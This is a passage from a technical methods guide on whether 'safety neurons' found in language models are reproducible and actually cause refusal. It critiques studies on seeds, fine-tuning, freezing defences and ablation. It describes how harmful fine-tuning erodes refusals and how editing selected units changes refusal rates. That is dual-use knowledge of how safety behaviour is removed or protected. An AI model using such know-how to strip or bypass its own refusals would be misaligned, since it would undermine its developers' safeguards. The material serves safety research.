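Bootstrap samples overstate agreement when there are few prompts, because they all share the chance peculiarities of the original set. With 20 prompts of each kind, two bootstrap lists in the running example would share about 35 per cent of their neurons, while lists from two fresh sets of prompts would share only 23 per cent. With 200 of each kind, the difference nearly disappears. Testing whether the selection holds for prompts from a new source still requires repeating it on those prompts, because the bootstrap only resamples the original ones.

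Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses random half-samples instead and provides an error guarantee. It keeps the units selected in more than a share π of the half-samples, where π is above one half. If each half-sample selects q of n units on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,n}$$

For Llama-2-7B with q = 2,500, the limit is about 22 neurons at π = 0.9 and about 89 at π = 0.6. The 2026 study of invented references described earlier used this approach. The guarantee assumes that the irrelevant units are interchangeable, which is doubtful for neurons whose activations vary and correlate to different degrees. Like the FDR, the limit does not count neurons that track punctuation.

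The irreproducible discovery rate compares the rankings from two replicates instead of two lists with a fixed cut-off. Statisticians introduced it in 2011 for genomic experiments. It assumes that some units have ranks that agree across the replicates and the rest have unrelated ranks, and it estimates the probability that each unit belongs to the second group. The researcher then keeps as many top units as possible while their average probability stays below, say, 5 per cent.

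For safety neurons, the two replicates should use prompts from different sources. Otherwise a neuron that responds to a full stop would rank high in both and count as reproducible. Even with different sources, the method would reject few neurons in a model like the running example, where every neuron's difference is real and the two rankings agree closely throughout, so the researcher would still need to set a minimum effect.

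## Checking the neurons against new training seeds and fine-tuned models

Repeating a selection on new prompts tests the same model again. Retraining or fine-tuning a chatbot changes its weights, so the old list of safety neurons may no longer apply. Researchers often test for this by changing the seed, the number that starts a random number generator. But papers use "seed" for several kinds of repetition, and some are much easier tests to pass than others.

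| What the researcher repeats | What stays the same | What a high overlap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the prompts | The model | The list does not depend on which prompts someone happened to draw |
| Safety training, from one base model | The pretrained weights, and so the starting role of every neuron | Safety training relies on much the same neurons each time |
| Pretraining, from new random weights, and then safety training | The architecture and usually the data | Models of this kind tend to develop similar safety neurons |

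Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It costs far more than safety training, so researchers rarely repeat it.

The seed used to fit the selection method can also change which neurons it selects. Behrouzi and colleagues refitted their linear probes with different seeds on the same model and prompts. The Jaccard overlap between the selected sets averaged 76.8 per cent over ten models, and was as low as 63.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. When they changed the harmful dataset instead, the overlap averaged 90.2 per cent, which they take as a sign that the neurons respond to harm in general.

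Surprisingly, new data changes the list less than a new seed does. If the probes for both datasets started from the same random weights, those weights could still influence the fitted probes and push the same neurons over the cut-off both times. Using a different seed for each dataset would test this.

### Five rounds of safety training

Chen and colleagues repeated the safety training with different seeds, producing five supervised and five DPO models, and each time selected the neurons whose activations the training had changed most. Both the overlap between the lists and their rank correlation exceeded 95 per cent. Copying the selected neurons' activations into the models without safety training had a similar effect in all five trials.

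Two random lists of 20,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B would share only 5.7 per cent, so chance does not explain the agreement. The team's helpfulness training is a tougher comparison, because it yielded about 15,000 of the same neurons. If training for a different purpose reproduces three-quarters of the list, a new seed should reproduce more.

The test is lenient for two reasons. All five runs began from the same pretrained model, and the team's rescaling technique, called (IA)³, learns only one multiplier for each neuron:

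$$a_i'=\ell_i\,a_i$$

Neuron 500 therefore responds to the same patterns and adds the same vector to the model's running representation in every run. The runs can also differ only slightly, because (IA)³ trains only 0.005 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

The score adds to the agreement. If changes passed on from earlier layers are small, neuron i's score is approximately

$$S_i\approx\big|\ell_i^{\text{SFT}}-\ell_i^{\text{DPO}}\big|\times\text{RMS}(a_i)$$

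where RMS is the root mean square, a measure of how large the neuron's activations typically are. That size comes from the pretrained model and is nearly the same in every run, so a neuron with large activations tends to score high whatever the seed. Suppose the multipliers changed purely at random, and the logarithm of the typical activation had a standard deviation of 1 across neurons. The scores from two runs would still have a rank correlation of a little over 0.4. That is far below 0.95, so the training probably did favour the same neurons each time, but some of the agreement would have appeared anyway.

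Developers often change all of a model's weights during safety training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its effect on safety neurons is unknown, though they point to earlier work suggesting that DPO leaves many toxicity-related weights largely unchanged. Under full fine-tuning, a neuron can start responding to something else, so the same five-seed test could give a much lower overlap.

### Why neuron numbers mean nothing across pretraining runs

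Suppose model A has a layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 responds to harmful requests and adds the vector v to the running representation, while neuron 2 responds to commas and adds the vector u. Model B is otherwise identical, but the two neurons have swapped places. The layer adds the two contributions, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so A and B answer every prompt identically. But a search for safety neurons would select neuron 1 in A and neuron 2 in B, so the overlap would be zero.

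Reordering the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ in the same way, never changes what the layer computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 11,008 neurons has 11,008! equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one training settles near. If we shuffled the neurons within each layer of Llama-2-7B and selected the top 5 per cent again, the new list would overlap with the original no more than a random list would, assuming the selected neurons are spread evenly over the layers.

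The sign and size of a neuron's activation are also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of the neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and its column in $W_{\text{down}}$ reverses the sign of its activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. A rule that keeps only neurons with higher activations on harmful prompts could therefore select a neuron in one model and reject its equivalent in another. Doubling the row and halving the column also leaves the output unchanged, but it doubles the raw difference in mean activation.

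The usual solution is to match neurons by what they respond to:

1. Run the same large collection of ordinary text through both models and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron in model A, calculate its correlation with every neuron in model B.
3. Take the neuron with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, as its match. A stricter version allows each neuron in B to be matched only once.
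4. Count the match only if the correlation is well above what chance would produce.

The researcher needs a lot of text, because they are again picking the best of many noisy correlations. With one activation from each of 400 prompts, the best of 352,256 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of about 0.23 by chance.

It also has to be ordinary text. In an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, two neurons that each separate the groups with an effect size of d have a correlation of

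$$r=\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}$$

even if they have nothing else in common. For d = 2 this is 0.5. Matching neurons on the identification set would make almost any two lists of safety neurons look alike.

### How many units have a counterpart

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied this kind of matching to GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They compared the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they had a close counterpart in the other models. These were small models without safety training, so the figure may not hold for current chatbots. If it did, most neurons on any safety list would have no equivalent in a model pretrained from another seed, and a list of 17,600 neurons with 880 matches (5 per cent) would be no more reproducible than neurons in general.

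*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, extended the question to attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. It compared, layer by layer, what heads learned in language models of several sizes trained from different random weights. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and instability was greater in deeper models. In the deeper layers, unstable heads mattered more to the model's performance than stable heads in the same layer, so the instability isn't limited to unimportant heads.

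Zhao and colleagues (2025) located 77 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in attention layers, so the stability of attention heads matters here. The running representation that all layers read from and add to was comparatively stable across runs. A monitor that reads this representation may therefore be easier to rebuild for a new model than a list of individual heads. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable.

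Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with learned features that are often easier to interpret, but those features also depend on the seed used to train the autoencoder. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared. The language model stayed the same, so this test is closer to Behrouzi and colleagues' repeated probe fitting than to repeated pretraining. Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued the same year that better design choices help, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. Anyone who publishes a list of "safety features" should therefore retrain the autoencoder with a different seed before drawing conclusions about the model.

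### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but keeps its neurons in the same order, so researchers can compare the original and fine-tuned models by neuron number. The same holds for adapters such as LoRA. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate another model's answers. If the new model starts from its own random weights, its neuron numbers don't correspond to the original's, so researchers need to match the neurons before comparing them.

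A set of safety neurons can survive fine-tuning in three separate respects:

- **Membership:** a new selection on the fine-tuned model picks the same neurons.
- **Activation difference:** the original neurons still respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts.
- **Causal effect:** changing the original neurons still changes refusal.

Fine-tuning can change the strength of the neurons' signal or its effect on refusal without changing which neurons are selected. If it halved every neuron's difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, the ranking and the list of selected neurons would stay the same, although the signal would be weaker. The neurons could also keep responding to harmful prompts while later layers stopped using their output, so that the model no longer refused.

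*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 refusal neurons in a base model and 200 in its instruction-tuned version. Only 17 were on both lists in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B, but random lists would almost never share that many. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 neurons, so two random lists would share 0.3 neurons on average, or about one if both were concentrated in the last three layers, as the real lists were.

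Turning a base model into a chatbot changes it much more than ordinary fine-tuning does, and base models seldom refuse. Neurons close to the cut-off may also account for some of the turnover. Similar turnover occurred among neurons selected for other abilities. Those selected for knowledge of capital cities had 29 and 58 in common, and those for subject–verb agreement had 39 and 24.

**Activation difference.** *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) followed fixed sets of neurons in five code-writing models. The team fitted probes on 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless requests, selected 1,498 to 4,524 neurons per model, and then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. Afterwards, 43.7 to 55.2 per cent of the selected neurons were less active on harmful requests. Random changes would also lower the activity of about half the neurons, and the share was below half in four of the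 five models, yet the paper describes the result as extensive suppression.

The models' behaviour changed far more. The estimated probability that a response would open with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The selected neurons' activity on harmful requests showed no general decline even though refusals almost disappeared, so it is a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned model is still safe. The comparison used only harmful requests, so it does not show whether the gap in activity between harmful and harmless requests narrowed.

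Tian and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the model to keep refusing a few harmful prompts during fine-tuning. Of the neurons that had become less active without the defence, 63.4 to 76.7 per cent were more active with it. The team interprets this as a rebound, but selection alone could produce it. Suppose the two fine-tuned models each differ from the original by independent random changes of similar size. If a neuron's activity fell in the undefended model, there is a 50 per cent chance that it rose in the defended one and a 25 per cent chance that it fell by less, so 75 per cent of these neurons would be more active with the defence. If the changes had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 67 per cent. The defence did restore many refusals, but these neuron counts do not explain how.

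Behrouzi and colleagues reused neuron sets from ten original models in specialized versions that other developers had fine-tuned for tasks such as medicine, finance and Korean. Attacks succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time on average against the specialized versions, compared with 44.5 per cent against the originals. Retraining only the old safety neurons cut the specialized versions' rate to 0.8 per cent, so the old list was still useful for choosing which neurons to train. But the researchers did not select neurons again in the specialized models, test what the old ones did before retraining, or compare them with a random set. Training can give neurons a role they did not have before, so the result does not show whether the original neurons still caused refusals before retraining.

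### Is there a separate region to protect?

If safety occupied its own region of a model, a developer could fine-tune the model without changing that region. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a version of this idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. Several defences treat these directions as a "safety subspace".

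The team then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each change that lay within the subspace. The subspace contained equal shares of the harmful change and the maths change, and no more of either than random subspaces of the same size did. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful change. The team also mixed harmful examples into the maths training and found that removing the part of the change that lay in the subspace reduced both harmfulness and maths ability.

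Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes produced by different kinds of training. The overlap between harmful training and safety training was never the largest. In models tuned only for safety, the changes from maths training overlapped more with the safety changes than those from harmful training did. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

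These results are evidence against defences that filter whole subspaces, but they only partly concern safety neurons. A small set of neurons could contribute to refusal without showing up in the largest changes to the weights. The team's activation test is similarly limited because it compared the directions in which activations vary most on maths problems and on harmful prompts. It could miss a consistent difference in a direction where they vary less.

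### Does freezing safety units preserve refusals?

Researchers who tried to protect safety units reached different conclusions. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical and found that further fine-tuning could still erode refusals. They suggested that training creates alternative pathways around the frozen weights. Shen Li and colleagues (2025) froze a block of consecutive middle layers and reported that this preserved much of the model's safety. Zhao and colleagues (2025) strengthened selected neurons before the later fine-tuning and froze nothing during it, though researchers sometimes cite their paper in support of freezing.

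Zhao and colleagues reasoned that ordinary fine-tuning damages safety by altering the safety neurons that are also foundation neurons, the ones selected with Wikipedia text. They therefore gave models extra safety training that updated only the other safety neurons. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

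| Model | Before maths training | After, no preparation | After, all safety neurons trained first | After, only non-foundation safety neurons trained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

Maths scores after training differed by less than two percentage points between the three versions of each model. The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests the test used about 100 prompts. If so, the fall from 79 to 41 per cent would be about six standard errors and the fall from 41 to 26 a little over two. The small gains from training all safety neurons first could easily be noise. Preparing an equally large random set of non-foundation neurons would have shown whether the safety neurons themselves mattered.

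Freezing a neuron's weights does not freeze its activation, because the input from earlier layers can still change. This helps explain the disagreement between Wei and colleagues and Shen Li and colleagues. Suppose a harmful prompt gives a neuron a gate input of 2, which the function φ in Llama models turns into 1.76. If fine-tuning alters the earlier layers so that the input becomes −1, φ gives −0.27, and the neuron's contribution nearly vanishes even though its own weights have not changed. Fine-tuning can also change later layers so that they no longer respond to the neuron's output, or so that they cancel it.

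Freezing a block of whole layers gives fine-tuning fewer ways to bypass the frozen weights, but it also reduces the model's capacity to learn anything, which could explain some of the benefit. A fair test would freeze an equally large block elsewhere in the model and compare the two at the same performance on the new task. Which layers to freeze is also uncertain, since Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published layer boundaries.

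Freezing the listed neurons may still slow the loss of refusals, particularly when fine-tuning is short or the frozen region is large. It does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing, so developers have to test the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

### A procedure for comparing models

1. **Choose the checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Start with the base model and repeat its safety training with at least five seeds, using full fine-tuning if that is how the deployed model was made. Then fine-tune one of the resulting models on several ordinary tasks, with and without adapters, and save it at several points. To test repeated pretraining at modest cost, a researcher could add safety training to PolyPythias, a public collection of small models with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes.

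2. **Match the units.** Use neuron numbers for models that share pretrained weights, but check on ordinary text that each neuron's activations still correlate with its earlier ones. For separately pretrained or distilled models, match by correlation and report how many of the selected units have no acceptable match.

3. **Select again.** Run the whole selection on each model, with a separate sample of prompts for each. Compare the overlap with what two samples of prompts give on one unchanged model.

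4. **Measure the original list.** Record its effect sizes on the confirmation set before and after fine-tuning. Reusing the original scores from the identification set would make the winner's curse look like damage from fine-tuning.

5. **Repeat the intervention.** Change the original neurons in each new model and measure refusals again. Do the same with a layer-matched random control, a random set with the same number of units in each layer.

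The unchanged-model baseline in step 3 can change the conclusion. In the running example, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per sample, two samples share only 64 per cent of their top neurons even when the model is the same. If fine-tuning changes the neurons so that their true differences before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the overlap falls to about 51 per cent. Compared with 100 per cent overlap, fine-tuning seems to have removed about half the safety neurons, but most of that loss would have occurred without it.

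A second baseline is a list of neurons selected in the same way for an unrelated ability, such as grammar. If both lists lose neurons at the same rate after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has not affected safety neurons in particular. With five seeds, the ten pairs of models are again not independent, so a confidence interval should come from resampling models rather than pairs.

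## Testing whether the selected neurons cause refusal

To find out whether a neuron influences refusal, researchers have to change the neuron and see whether the model's answers change. A difference in its activity between harmful and harmless prompts does not show this influence, even if the difference recurs in every sample of prompts and every retrained model.

### Why a stable difference need not be a cause

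Let R be a refusal score, such as how strongly the model favours opening its answer with a refusal. If neuron j's activation is higher by $\Delta_j$ on harmful prompts, its contribution to the rise in R is roughly

$$\text{effect}_j\approx g_j\,\Delta_j,\qquad g_j=\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_j}$$

where $g_j$ is the change in R for each unit of extra activation. Ranking by mean difference uses $\Delta_j$ and ignores $g_j$. A neuron with a difference of 2.0 and a g of 0.001 contributes 0.002, while one with a difference of 0.2 and a g of 0.05 contributes five times as much. If g is negative, a neuron that is more active on harmful prompts pushes against refusal.

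Perhaps only a few of the candidate neurons cause refusal. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 88 neurons per model as causal out of roughly 2,000 candidates, though they did not test them all.

Researchers start an intervention test by setting the selected neurons' activations to zero, holding them at an average value, or replacing them with activations from another model. A neuron's activation may rarely be zero, so zeroing thousands of neurons can damage a model regardless of what those neurons do.

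The test also needs a control that changes the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer, because changing that many units anywhere will have some effect, and the effect depends on the layer. The test prompts should not have been used to select the neurons. Researchers also have to measure over-refusal and general ability, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts.

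Eswar and colleagues distinguish three properties that such tests can establish. A set of neurons is sufficient if changing it produces the effect, specific if changing comparable random sets does not, and necessary if the effect cannot occur without it. Their experiments test sufficiency and specificity but deliberately leave out necessity.

### Copying activations from a safety-trained model

Chen and colleagues tested sufficiency by copying activations between models. For each new token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and copied its activations for the 20,000 selected neurons into the model without safety training, which then chose the token. They had selected the neurons using one collection of prompts, and they tested them on 200 prompts from each of four others. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were.

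They report that about 5 per cent of the neurons restored over 90 per cent of the safety performance. That figure appears to compare the harm scores themselves, and the model without safety training already scored as fairly safe on some prompts. The share of the improvement that copying recovered is more informative and can be calculated from the published scores.

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
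|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The average is 84 per cent, still a large effect. Copying the same number of random neurons, matched by layer, had no visible effect, and the p-values for the difference ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

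The random control is weaker than it looks because it matches the number of neurons and their layers but not the size of the change. The selected neurons were chosen because their activations differ most between the two models. Most random neurons barely differ, so copying their activations does almost nothing. A stricter control would copy the activations of neurons that a different kind of training had changed just as much. The same objection applies to another of the team's checks, in which sets of 20,000 lower-ranked neurons had rapidly diminishing effects.

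The training method also guaranteed that the safety gain could be found in feed-forward neurons, because it rescaled those neurons and changed nothing else. Copying all of them would have reproduced the safety-trained model exactly. The experiment shows how few of them are enough, but it cannot show whether attention would matter after ordinary safety training.

A set of 20,000 neurons can be sufficient even if many of them contribute nothing. Safety improved gradually as Chen and colleagues copied more neurons, which suggests that many neurons each contribute a little, but this does not justify calling any particular one a safety neuron. The top neurons do not look like harm detectors individually either. When the team checked which words these neurons promote, they found groups such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

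The harm score cannot detect over-refusal, because refusing to answer an innocent question is harmless. A further experiment gives some idea of the effect on helpfulness. The team copied the activations of the roughly 15,000 neurons that both safety training and helpfulness training had changed from the safety-trained model into the helpfulness-trained one. This made all three models safer but less helpful.

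### A stable ranking of the wrong units

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar and colleagues tested several ways of ranking units, first on general language ability and then on refusal. Each unit is a row of a weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward part of a layer. Setting the row to zero permanently turns off one of that matrix's outputs, without retraining.

They compared seven rankings, or selectors, in five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One is random and one uses only weight size. Wanda multiplies weight size by the typical size of the weights' inputs, and mean activation averages the size of a row's output. The other three are attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributed to a particular output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network one layer at a time. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the output's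 sensitivity to a row as the input grows from zero to its actual value. The last selector averages the LRP and IG rankings.

The researchers removed the 30 per cent of rows that each selector ranked least important, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They also checked how well a ranking based on 8 text samples matched one based on 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are removed.

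| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| LRP and IG averaged | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most stable rankings performed worst. A model that guessed every token at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of its vocabulary, so essential rows were ranked as dispensable in both. Removing only 10 per cent of rows gave a perplexity of 8,689 when the rows were chosen by mean activation and 18 when they were chosen by IG.

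Mean activation is stable because the typical size of a row's output hardly depends on the input text. That makes it easy to measure repeatedly, but a row with small outputs can still be essential.

The stability and perplexity tests show that a correlation of 0.99 between repeated rankings is no evidence that the top units cause anything. They are not direct evidence against selection by mean difference, because the mean-activation selector ignores the sign of the activation and does not subtract activity on harmless prompts from activity on harmful ones. The tests also used ordinary text rather than harmful requests.

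### The fold-change dispute in genetics

Geneticists argued about the same distinction in the 2000s. Researchers used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to list the genes that differed most between two samples. Critics considered the chips unreliable because similar experiments produced very different lists. A consortium that tested the technology attributed the disagreement between lists to the ranking method. It recommended ranking genes by fold change instead of by a t-test's p-value. Fold change is the ratio of a gene's activity in the two samples, which is a mean difference on a logarithmic scale.

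Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008) set out the consortium's evidence in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*. For each of five brands of chip, three laboratories measured the same two samples five times each. For most brands, gene lists ranked by fold change overlapped by almost 90 per cent between laboratories, even with only 20 genes. Lists of up to 100 genes ranked by p-value overlapped by 20 to 40 per cent.

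With five measurements per sample, the t-statistic is very noisy. Shi and colleagues calculated that a gene with a true fourfold difference would typically have a measured fold change between 3.5 and 4.5, but a t-statistic anywhere from 9 to 37. They recommended removing genes with a high p-value, then ranking the rest by fold change. Because the list of genes that truly differ is usually unknown, they suggested using agreement between laboratories and technologies as a substitute.

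Witten and Tibshirani (2007), in *A comparison of fold-change and the t-statistic for microarray data analysis*, had already objected that a reproducible list need not be accurate. To prove it, they invented a deliberately poor statistic,

$$P=\bar x^3-\bar y^3$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are a gene's average log activity in the two samples. Lists ranked by P were more reproducible than lists ranked by fold change in all the data they examined, but P was inaccurate in both of their simulations. They attribute its reproducibility to noisy genes, which give large values every time. Factoring the formula suggests another reason:

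$$\bar x^3-\bar y^3=(\bar x-\bar y)(\bar x^2+\bar x\bar y+\bar y^2)$$

The second factor depends on the gene's overall activity, which hardly changes between experiments. Mean activation has a similar advantage when ranking rows of a language model.

In the simulation by Witten and Tibshirani that kept each gene's real mean and variability, which ranking was more accurate depended on how they defined the true list. Fold change was better at finding the largest absolute changes, while the t-statistic was better at finding changes that were large relative to a gene's noise. They concluded that choosing between the two measures is a biological question.

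An unstable list can still be mostly correct. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, p-value rankings rarely selected a gene with no true difference, even though the lists differed greatly between runs. There were more true differences than places on the list, and each run selected a different sample of them.

Safety-neuron studies usually have hundreds of prompts, so their t-statistics are much steadier than those from five measurements. But ranking by raw mean difference still favours neurons with large activations, and neither ranking accounts for a neuron's influence on refusal, $g_j$. Researchers can measure that influence directly by changing the neurons.

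### Installing refusal by removing rows

Eswar and colleagues next tested whether their selectors could find rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. They used four instruction-tuned models and five categories of request, covering hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal. For the team's matched pairs, the attribution methods scored how much each row pushed the model toward complying with the harmful prompt, minus the same score for the matched harmless prompt. A penalty protected rows that matter for ordinary text. The team then removed the highest-scoring rows and tested the model on 500 new harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones.

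In Llama-3.1-8B, edits based on the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 per cent. The unedited model refused 49 per cent of the hateful requests. For LRP, the team also compared the selected rows with three random sets matched by layer in each category. The table shows those results and the edited models' scores on school maths problems (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU).

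| Category | Rows removed | Refused, selected rows | Refused, random rows | Maths (unedited: 51%) | Exams (unedited: 68%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 29% | 61% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% | 23% | 62% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 0% | 23% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 0% | 23% |

This is good evidence that the selected rows are sufficient and specific for hate, crime and adult content. With only three random sets for comparison, the p-value in a single category can't be below 0.25, but the selected rows outperformed them by a wide margin in all five categories. The team appears to have used the test prompts to pick the best of 36 settings, which inflates the refusal rates, though probably by only a few percentage points.

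The medical and legal results are much less convincing, even though medical requests show the largest gap between selected and random rows. The edited models solved no maths problems and scored at chance on four-option exam questions. Removing a random 10 per cent of rows probably damages a model even more, and a model that can no longer write sentences will not produce recognizable refusals. This damage may therefore explain the near-zero refusal rates of the random sets.

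Removing random rows also affects refusal at lower levels, since in the hate category it made the model refuse less often than the unedited model. Removing the selected rows in that category gave a refusal rate 54 percentage points higher than removing random ones, but only about 33 points higher than the unedited model's.

On SorryBench, another collection of harmful requests, the edited models refused 76 to 98 per cent of the hate and crime prompts. Eswar and colleagues take this as evidence that the edit made the models actually refuse, not just use the wording of a refusal. But models edited with the random selector refused 78 and 84 per cent of the same prompts, so SorryBench hardly distinguishes well-chosen rows from random ones.

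Selecting neurons by mean activation did not install refusal in any category, and refusals fell instead. This selector, too, used only the size of the activations and did not compare harmful and harmless prompts. No attribution method was best in every model. IG did better than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but the two were about even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A selector that works in one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

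### Do units chosen by a contrast matter more?

A closer test of selection by mean difference comes from outside safety research. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing activity on ten stories about a person's false belief with activity on ten stories about an outdated photograph, and for mathematics units by comparing activity on hard and easy sums.

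They then set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and measured how much the models' accuracy fell on six benchmarks. For comparison, they did the same with the bottom 1 per cent and with 15 random selections. Zeroing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than zeroing the top or random ones. Zeroing the units selected for mathematics also reduced accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing the units selected for theory of mind did.

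Ten stories per side is a very small sample. If the units resembled the neurons in the running example, the reliability ratio would be 0.31, and two lists of the top 1 per cent from different stories would share only about 6 per cent of their units. The failure may therefore be due more to the small sample than to a problem with contrasts in general. The bottom units are also a questionable control. If the ranking kept the sign of the difference, they were the units most active on the control stories, and could be just as involved in the task as the top units.

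The team selected outputs of whole layers, which feed into every later layer, so zeroing them is a cruder change than altering single neurons inside the feed-forward layer. Contrasts can also identify units that matter for a task. A 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which Jamaa and colleagues built on, selected language units in a similar way and found that removing them significantly impaired language tasks.

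*Tripwire* provides evidence from safety research. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons by a contrast, and holding those neurons at high values produced refusals, which supports the claim that activating them is sufficient to cause refusal. But they chose the comparison neurons with a linear probe, and a layer-matched random set would test more directly whether the effect is specific to the selected neurons. A contrast can therefore find neurons that influence refusal, but a large contrast does not guarantee that a neuron does.

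### When different sets produce the same refusals

LRP and IG both installed refusal, but they selected mostly different rows. Their top 1 per cent lists had a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 per cent in every model and category, which for lists of equal size means that they shared 6 to 11 per cent of their rows. Random lists would share about 1 per cent. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can each produce it.

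The overlap gives a rough idea of how many suitable rows there might be, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. If each method drew its list at random from the same pool of useful rows, and that pool contained P per cent of all rows, two lists of 1 per cent would share a fraction 1/P of their members. Sharing 6 to 11 per cent would then imply a pool of about 9 to 17 per cent of all rows. A random 1 per cent of rows would contain few members of such a pool, which would explain why the random controls failed.

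This estimate is crude because the methods don't select rows at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, IG tends to select rows in early layers and LRP in late ones, which lowers the overlap and makes the pool look larger. The two lists for that model also share about 1,100 to 1,500 rows, so a simpler explanation may be that those rows account for most of each list's effect on refusal. Removing only the shared rows, and then only the others, would show whether the sets are interchangeable.

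If they are, two lists can have little overlap and still each cause refusal. But low overlap does refute the stronger claim that refusal happens in only one place, such as the 2025 claim by Zhao and colleagues that the neurons they identified are exclusively responsible for safety.

Li and colleagues apply a stricter standard, convergent identifiability, which requires different sets of prompts to identify the same safety region even when the prompts concern different kinds of harm. Their ten-way overlaps mostly fell between 0.28 and 0.72. They think regions that change with the prompts may be too unstable for developers to constrain reliably during fine-tuning.

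Their criterion is too strict as a test of causation, since two different sets can both be causes, but their concern about protection is justified. Changing one set may be enough to make a model refuse more, but freezing that set may not preserve refusals during fine-tuning, because training can weaken them by changing other weights. Experiments that induce refusal by changing a set therefore do not show that freezing it will protect refusal. The selected set also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the rows that LRP selected for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45, but neither set overlapped by more than 0.13 with the rows selected for medical or legal harms.

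Redundancy can also be useful. Defences such as *NeuronGuard* are designed to create it, so that disabling any one small group of neurons does not stop the model from refusing. If such a defence works as intended, a search of the trained model should find many different sets of neurons that can each produce refusal, and little overlap between them would be a good sign.

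## A standard for reporting and judging a safety-neuron claim

Most tests of a safety-neuron claim take minutes once the model's activations are recorded. Their order matters because choosing k or a prompt set after seeing the results makes the later tests less trustworthy. The procedure below is for studies that compare harmful with harmless prompts, but most of it also applies to other ways of scoring units.

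### The procedure

1. State which of the four claims the study will test, and for which models, languages and kinds of harm. Record the claim in one dated sentence.
2. Fix the score, the token, k and any filters. Record them, along with every alternative the team has already tried.
3. Plan the sample size from a pilot. Record the pilot's reliability ratio and the overlap it predicts.
4. Split the prompts into an identification set, a set for tuning any intervention, and a confirmation set with its own sources and categories. Record each prompt's source, category and twin.
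5. Run the whole pipeline on the nulls, including shuffled labels and one harmless source against another. Record the kth highest score from each.
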